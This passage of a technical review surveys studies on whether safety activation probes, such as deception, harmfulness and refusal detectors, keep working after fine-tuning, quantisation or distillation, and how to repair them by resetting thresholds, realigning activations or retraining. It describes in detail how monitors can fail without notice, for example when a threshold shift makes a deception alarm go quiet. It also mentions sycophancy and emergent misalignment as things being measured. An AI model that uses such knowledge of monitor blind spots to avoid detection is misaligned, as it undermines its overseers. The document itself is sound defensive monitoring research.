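Each probe was trained and tested within one model, so the experiment tests how concepts relate to each other, not whether a frozen probe works across models. Rotating the whole activation space would leave the AUC unchanged, so a rotation can't explain the change in AUC. Post-training must have altered how sycophantic lying relates to other falsehoods, or how much the activations vary along the probe's direction. The cosine similarities between the probes also fell, which supports the first explanation. Qwen models gave similar results.

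Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but they didn't test whether undoing the separation would reduce sycophancy. This matters for monitoring because, after an update, a factual truth probe can pass every test on simple statements and still miss more of the lies that post-training has made more common. However, training a probe on all the domains together did recover a direction that also worked for sycophancy.

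### Fixed trait directions as a monitor for fine-tuning

Most of these studies fit a new direction at each stage. Developers can instead keep a set of directions fixed and watch how fine-tuning moves the model along them. They might fit directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice and dishonesty in the original model, scale each to length 1, and then run the same prompts through every new checkpoint. The reading for trait i is

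change along trait i = (mean new activation − mean old activation) · u_i

where u_i is the fixed direction. This needs no new labels, and it could give early warning of emergent misalignment.

The method assumes that each direction represents the same trait after fine-tuning as before. Suppose training makes a model more sycophantic by 4 units but also turns the sycophancy direction by 60°. Measured along the old direction, the change is only 2 units, and it would be 0 if the direction had turned by 90°. The method can also show a change that didn't happen. If fine-tuning teaches the model a new answer format and adds the same vector to every activation, any part of that vector along the malice direction looks like an increase in malice, even though the activations for malicious and harmless inputs are as far apart as before.

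This assumption is particularly risky in cases of emergent misalignment. In the role-playing study, the directions of truth probes rotated far more after training that caused emergent misalignment than after training on personas, so the fixed coordinates may be least reliable when developers most need them. A large reading is still a useful sign that something has changed. To interpret it as a particular trait, developers need to refit a few of the directions at intervals and check that the old ones still separate labelled examples that show the trait from those that don't.

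How closely a fixed direction matches later refitted ones also depends on the checkpoint where it was fixed. For evaluation awareness in OLMo 3, a direction fixed at SFT would have stayed within 4° of the refitted one through all later stages, while one fixed in the base model would have been 34° to 44° off from the start.

### Is the first fine-tune always the large step?

Several of these results suggest that the step from base model to first fine-tune changes concept directions much more than the later stages do:

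| Concept and model | Base model to SFT | SFT to later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, OLMo 3 7B | Largest single shift of the direction | Directions closely clustered |
| Evaluation awareness, OLMo 3 | Cosine of 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) | Cosine of at least 0.998 |
| Refusal, OLMo 2 1B | An effective direction appears | Directions closely aligned, with larger effects |
| Truth, Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine already high | Cosine high |

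The first three rows are not fully independent, because they come from one family of models whose developers probably used similar methods for each generation. The first two rows also share a base model. The fourth row is an exception in that the truth direction barely changed at any stage. In that row, the later model was trained from the same starting model as the SFT model, rather than from the SFT model itself.

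Concept directions may turn more during SFT than during preference tuning simply because SFT changes the weights more, rather than because it is the first fine-tuning stage. Researchers could check this by dividing how far each direction turns by the overall change in the weights or activations, or by saving several checkpoints within SFT. If most of the turn happens in the first few hundred steps, while the model is learning the chat format, then the format is the likely cause.

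The emergent misalignment results show that later steps can be large too, so the pattern is better treated as a description of ordinary post-training than as a rule. It gives some reason to expect that a frozen harm probe will work on a successor model, if the probe was fitted after SFT and the successor comes from the same base model.

### What a base model's refusal direction measures

A base model may have no refusal direction for training to rotate. A difference of means always produces a vector, even in a model that never refuses, and in a base model that vector may mostly represent harmful subject matter. Suppose the first coordinate represents harmful content and the second represents refusal. The base model's vector is then (1, 0), and a chat model that has learned to refuse has the vector (1, 3). The cosine similarity between them is only 0.32, although neither concept's direction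 has rotated and the harmful-content component is unchanged.

The results from Du and colleagues fit this account fairly well. The base model rarely refused harmful requests, and ablating its own direction changed little. In the SFT model, adding the base direction caused refusals but ablating it had no effect, as expected if the direction carries a harmfulness signal that can trigger refusal but isn't the only trigger. Maruyama and Pace found the same asymmetry with directions they built to represent harmfulness. The agreement between the two sibling models also makes sense if both learned similar refusals on top of the same base.

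The account doesn't explain everything. Adding the base direction made the base model itself refuse 59% of harmless requests, so it already had some ability to refuse. Du and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model. This suggests that base models can respond to a refusal direction that the usual prompts don't reveal. Adding the base direction to the full chat model raised refusal only to 8%, which is surprisingly low if harmfulness still triggers refusal there. The direction may have been too short for that model, or applied at the wrong layer.

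The evaluation-awareness direction turned by 34° or more during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), even though steering along it already affected what the OLMo 3 base models wrote. In the 32B model, steering had its largest effect at the base stage. A missing behaviour in the base models therefore does not explain this shift either.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could first get the base model to refuse, for example by starting each prompt with several examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. They would give the chat model the same prompts. They could then compute each model's direction from harmful requests alone, subtracting the mean activation on requests the model answered from the mean on those it refused, so that harmful subject matter largely cancels out. If the base and chat directions agreed, the low cosine similarity in earlier work would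 mostly reflect a difference in behaviour. If they still disagreed at the same layer and token, the refusal direction would be new in post-training.

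## How often frozen probes fail after a model update, and how they are repaired

A concept direction can rotate during training without making an old probe useless, and how often frozen probes fail depends on how failure is measured. After many updates, a frozen probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but it flags harmless prompts several times as often.

### A benchmark of 2,520 cases

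Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. The probes detected four properties: harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse, as distinct from safe requests that only sound dangerous. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan fitted a separate probe on each of five overlapping samples of the training data. Three updates weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations (cells) of model, update, property, layer, and training sample.

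Five of the updates were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits (typically 4 or 8 instead of 16) to save memory. The others were fine-tunes. *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, keeps each weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. At the rank of 16 used here, the correction to a 4096-by-4096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *QLoRA* trains such a correction on top of a quantised model.

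| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate from the weights | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appeared in both models. The two LoRA rows contain the same fine-tunes run in two ways, and almost exactly the same cells failed in both, so the cause must be the change in weights. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, four per model, so the percentages are less precise than the number of cells suggests.

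The higher figure for QLoRA is also hard to interpret because its training data was about safety, while the LoRA rows average over fine-tunes on general instructions, safety and removing personal information. Comparing QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone would be fairer.

Failure rates varied just as much between properties. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cells for personal information, 35.9% for harmfulness, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for refusal. These figures include quantised models, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 drops of that size. The rate among fine-tuned models alone must therefore have been at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal.

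Part of this difference comes from the probes' AUC before the update, which had a median of 0.993 for refusal and 0.848 for personal information. If scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a drop of 0.05 from these medians means losing about 35% of the separation between the classes for refusal, but only 19% for personal information. The refusal probes could therefore lose more separation before their AUC fell by 0.05. But their median change in AUC corresponds to a loss of only about 8%, compared with 31% for personal information, so they still seem more robust.

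Duan suggests that personal information may lie along low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can easily disturb, and notes that some of the fine-tunes directly changed how the model handles such information. Those direct changes can't fully explain why the probes for personal information got worse, because their AUC also fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under safety-related fine-tunes. Safety training left the refusal probes fairly stable, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the probe for it.

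New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98.1% of the loss across 42 cells. The information had therefore usually moved rather than disappeared, although a refitted probe's success doesn't prove that the model still represents the property in the same way.

A smaller check in the same paper suggests that deception detectors may be especially affected, because they usually read the model's response. Across 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the response, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt.

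### Larger updates that did little harm

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos found much smaller losses after much more training. The study used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 samples from its larger R1 model. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs unsafe requests, such as how to kill a person, with safe ones that use the same alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

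The direction from safe to unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35° in the successor models, but the AUC of the frozen probes, initially 0.88 to 0.93, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on types of prompt left out of training. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. Some losses on XSTest could be larger than measured, because the intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045 and are probably too narrow.

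Some of this turning was not specific to safety. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median, and distillation turned most of them about as much as it turned the safety direction. The frozen probes kept 88–98% of the separation that new probes achieved on the distilled models, more than the 82–86% expected from the angle if the activations spread equally in all directions. Part of the turn may therefore have been in directions that do not affect the probes' output.

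A probe that only recognises words would transfer well too, because the words in a prompt don't change when the model does. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.73, at least 0.15 below the probes. On OR-Bench its AUC was 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the probes on the base models. The XSTest result is good evidence that something beyond vocabulary carried over. The OR-Bench evidence is weaker, especially for the Llama model, where the probe beat the classifier by only 0.03.

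Tsatsos also tested probes on models trained only by reinforcement learning. These models' activations were almost identical to the base models', with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Because the activations barely changed, this result doesn't show whether probes still work after a larger change.

### Reconciling the two studies

The two studies roughly agree on the data they share. Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest, and their median change in AUC was only −0.005. Tsatsos did not study personal information, the most fragile property in Duan's benchmark.

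But the dataset doesn't explain everything. Bakker and Louizos followed Duan's design with XSTest and two Qwen2.5 models. After LoRA or QLoRA training on just 256 or 512 examples of refusal, ordinary probes lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC. The amount of training is evidently a poor predictor of how much AUC a probe loses.

The choice of layer probably matters. Tsatsos chose the layer where the two classes were easiest to separate, while the other two studies averaged over the same six layers, starting at layer 4. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports changes in AUC of at most 0.006 at the selected layers but losses of up to 0.106 at other layers. But drops of 0.05 or more were rare in that study at any layer, so the choice of layer is at most part of the explanation.

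The choice of tokens may also matter. Duan's probes read only the last token, where a chat model is about to begin its answer, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. In their main analysis, Shire and Kim averaged over all the prompt's tokens, and AUC rose by 0.003 after one update. When they used only the last token, AUC fell by 0.048 after the same update, although they also chose a new layer for this test.

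Finally, Tsatsos compared the frozen probe's AUC on the successor with its AUC on the base model, which can hide a loss if the successor is easier to probe. Probes trained on the successors themselves had higher AUCs than the frozen ones in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so reusing the old probe caused a small but real loss. Running all four of Duan's probes on Tsatsos's models, with both choices of token, would help show which differences matter most.

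### Simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated an update by perturbing the embeddings that a safety classifier reads. A perturbation of size 0.02, which they equate to a turn of about 1°, reduced the classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is chance level. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so monitoring confidence would not have revealed the failure.

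Evidence from real updates points against their claim that such updates are probably even more damaging. In a preliminary run by Tsatsos, the frozen probes still worked after distillation turned individual prompts' activations by an average of roughly 16° to 38°, depending on the model.

The likely reason is that real updates move activations in a coordinated way that largely preserves how the inputs are arranged relative to one another. Random noise that differs from input to input can destroy that arrangement, and no map can restore it. Such noise would need to be about eight times as large as the spread of scores within each class to reduce a linear probe's AUC from 0.85 to even 0.55. The simulation is evidence that classifiers can be confidently wrong, but weak evidence about how often updates break them.

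### Why AUC can miss a broken alarm

Suppose honest and deceptive transcripts have scores with a standard deviation of 1 and means 3 apart. The team sets its threshold 2.33 above the honest mean, so 1% of honest transcripts set off the alarm. If an update raises every score by 1, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new honest mean, and about 9% of honest transcripts now exceed it. The ranking hasn't changed, so neither has the AUC:

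| Change in the scores | False positives | Deceptive transcripts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All rise by 1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
| All fall by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |
| Spread in each class grows by half | 6.0% | 67% | 0.921 |

With 100,000 honest transcripts a day, the second row means 9,200 false alarms instead of 1,000. The third row is more dangerous because nobody is likely to complain when a probe stops raising alarms.

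Shire and Kim looked for this failure in 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept both fixed after the update. They tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 tests in all. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one.

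The largest rise was in Mistral-7B, where the rate went from 1.01% in the base model to 15.12% in the chat version. No AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 cells. Five cells show the range:

| Update | False-positive rate, new divided by old | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
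| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference tuning | 1.05 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The ratio in the first row differs slightly from 15.12 divided by 1.01 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.

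The two OLMo rows fit the earlier finding that the first fine-tune usually changes concept directions more than later stages do, but the input format changed at the same time, from plain text to a chat template. Overall, the rate moved by at least a factor of two in eight of nine cells in the first group (mostly updates from base to chat models on plain text), but in only three of nine in the second (mostly later updates of chat models using their templates). Here too, Shire and Kim can't separate the effect of the kind of update from the effect of the format.

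In the Llama update, the false-positive rate tripled although CKA between the two models was at least 0.993 at every layer tested. A team that relied on either CKA or AUC would have missed the increase.

How much the false-positive rate rises also depends on which harmless prompts the team uses. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the rate rose by only 17% on a broad set of harmless prompts, but it more than doubled on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's frozen probes also flagged many harmless but alarming prompts, 29–42% in the base models and 38–68% in the distilled ones.

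### What moves the false-positive rate

Most of the change comes from the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. If these were μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and are μ₁ and σ₁ after it, Shire and Kim approximate each new score by

new score ≈ μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In tests that they specified before seeing the second group's results, this formula gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cells. The change in the mean alone was enough in 73%. Many of the cells were easy because their false-positive rate barely changed. Among the 22 where it did change, the full formula succeeded in 17 and the mean alone in 9. Because the formula needs scores from the new model, it can explain a change but not forecast it.

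A large enough update can shift activations relative to a frozen probe's threshold even if the shift is almost perpendicular to the probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on three datasets and measured how far the average harmless activation moved, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the shift had a length of 51 and a cosine of 0.041 with the probe direction, which is about 2° from perpendicular. The average activation therefore moved 51 × 0.041, or about 2.1 units, along the probe. After 25 steps on general instructions, it moved only about 0.04 units along the probe, in the opposite direction.

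Across layers, fine-tuning on the two safety datasets moved the false-positive rate 5 to 7 times as far from its target as fine-tuning on the general one. The effect was largest after 25 steps and smaller after 100 and 400, so a short fine-tune isn't necessarily safe. Each dataset had only one training run. One safety dataset contained some of the test prompts, but the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, did not and gave similar results.

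### Checking and resetting the threshold

The team can check its false-positive rate without new labels. It keeps the honest transcripts used to set the threshold, runs them through the new model, and counts how many trigger a false alarm. In Shire and Kim's first group of updates, this check flagged 94% of the layers where the rate on other prompts had doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89% of the rest. A check based on AUC flagged 2% of the layers where the rate had doubled or halved.

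Counting alarms requires a fairly large sample. At an alarm rate of 1%, 1,000 transcripts should produce about 10 alarms with a standard deviation of 3, so a count of 15 could easily be chance. With 5,000 transcripts, the expected count is 50 with a standard deviation of 7, and a doubling would be obvious.

If the false-positive rate has changed, the simplest repair is to reset the threshold. The team sorts the honest transcripts by their scores in the new model and places the threshold so that 1% lie above it. Shire and Kim found that this brought the false-positive rate on other prompts to within about 4% of its target in all nine cells of their first group; for instance, a target of 1% gave between 0.96% and 1.02%.

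Resetting the threshold doesn't repair the probe's ranking, so it can't guarantee the old detection rate. In the Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 40% before the update to 35% after the reset on one dataset, and from 71% to 63% on the other. In the other cells, it stayed close to its old value or rose.

The honest transcripts must also resemble those the alarm will be used on. Using unlabelled live traffic instead, and adjusting the threshold so that a constant share of it sets off the alarm, fails if the traffic changes. When Shire and Kim raised the share of harmful prompts from 1% to 5%, the threshold rose to keep the number of alarms down, and the probe caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

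### Restandardising the activations

Many probes subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation before computing a score. After an update, the team can recompute these means and standard deviations on the new model and keep the probe's weights and threshold. The data used to recompute them must have the same mixture of classes as the probe's original training data.

Suppose the average score is −1.5 for honest transcripts and 1.5 for deceptive ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall mean is 0. If the team recomputes the mean on honest transcripts alone, it subtracts −1.5 from every score, which raises each by 1.5. A threshold that gave 1% false positives now gives about 20%, even if the model hasn't changed.

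Shire and Kim found that, with balanced data, the false-positive rate after restandardising was 1.0 to 1.7 times its target. When 99% of the traffic was harmless, the rate was 5 to 10 times the target on one dataset and over 20 times on the other. Resetting the threshold is simpler and more accurate, and it needs no deceptive examples.

### Realigning the activations

If the ranking has deteriorated, the team can try fitting a map from the new model's activations to the old model's on unlabelled prompts, then applying the frozen probe to the mapped activations. This is the alignment method described earlier, used in reverse. One map per layer can serve every probe at that layer, but the team has to keep the old model or its saved activations.

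Duan tested realignment in 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and counted all 111 as repaired. The criterion was lenient, since a repair had to recover only half of the lost AUC or bring it back above 0.70, but the average recovery was much better than that. For personal information, the probes' AUC was 0.855 before the update and between 0.853 and 0.861 after repair. Random rotations and maps fitted on mismatched prompts made the probes much worse, so the success came from the real correspondence between the models.

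Realignment is less reliable for the threshold. Shire and Kim tested it on both groups of updates and on their LoRA fine-tunes, with nine cases in each set. With a ridge map, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a Procrustes rotation, it was off by that much in 6, 4 and 3 cases in the three sets, respectively. None of their probes had lost enough AUC to need repair, so these results don't contradict Duan's.

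A regression map such as ridge can restore the probe's ranking of transcripts but leave the old threshold wrong, because the map's predictions tend to be less spread out than the real activations. If the honest scores keep their mean but their standard deviation shrinks by 20%, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 2.9 above it. The false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.2%, but the probe will usually also miss more deception. Whatever the cause of the mismatch, the team should reset the threshold after realigning, using honest transcripts that it didn't use to fit the map.

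### Probes built to survive updates

Anchored probes, which describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, can reduce the damage in advance. After the refusal fine-tunes, Bakker and Louizos compared three kinds of probe:

| Model | Loss of AUC, ordinary probe | Loss, anchored probe on one layer | Loss, anchored probe on six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.0 to 9.8 points | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
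| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.8 to 8.1 points | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The probe that combined six layers was clearly the most robust. But in the larger model, the single-layer version did worse than an ordinary probe, so the benefit may come mostly from using several layers. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers would be a fairer comparison.

The results also don't support the explanation that anchors help because rotating the whole space preserves the angles between inputs. Those angles stay the same only if the new model also processes the anchors again. In these tests, the anchors kept their activations from the old model, so a rotation would have changed the angles. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors' activations with the new model, the six-layer probes sometimes did worse, with the loss in one Qwen2.5-3B setting rising from 3.6 to 6.5 points. The single-layer probes in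 the larger model improved but still lost more than the six-layer ones.

Anchored probes are most attractive when the next model comes from a new pretraining run, where an ordinary frozen probe is unlikely to work, but they can fail there too. One such probe, which predicts whether a model will solve a maths problem, had an AUC of about 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached 0.79. The team would therefore need some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the transfer had worked. It would also need to check the threshold, because the tests after fine-tuning measured only AUC.

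### When to retrain

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers after every model update. Retraining is the most dependable repair when a probe's ranking has failed, because it doesn't require the old and new activations to correspond. A retrained probe can also benefit if the update has made the concept easier to read from the activations, as Wu and Wei found for truth after post-training. Not every training stage brings this improvement. On OLMo 3 7B, the error of newly trained probes rose slightly, from 0.105 at the end of the second stage of pretraining to 0.111 in the released base model.

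Retraining is often unnecessary. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the updated models, the AUC typically changed by less than 0.01, because the old probes already ranked prompts well. A retrained probe would still need a new threshold, so retraining doesn't replace the simpler threshold check.

It makes sense for the team to check its deception alarm's false-positive rate first after every update. Suppose 460 of 5,000 stored honest transcripts set off the alarm in the new model instead of the expected 50. The team resets the threshold, then measures how many stored deceptive transcripts the alarm catches in the new model. If it caught 75% before the update and catches 74% now, the old probe can stay in use. If it catches only 50%, the team should realign the activations, reset the threshold again and repeat the test. The team needs to train a new probe only if realignment fails.

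Duan developed a method that predicts how much AUC a probe will lose, based on the kind of update, the layer and the old probe's properties. If the team has many probes, it can use these predictions to decide which to test first. The predicted and actual changes had rank correlations of about 0.67 to 0.72. A simple table of average losses did almost as well on a model not used in fitting. Neither method predicts changes in the false-positive rate, so every threshold still needs its own check.

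The old model wrote the stored transcripts, so the team also needs a sample of the new model's answers. Checking the honest ones for false alarms takes fairly little work, but finding and labelling enough deceptive ones may take almost as much as building a new detector.
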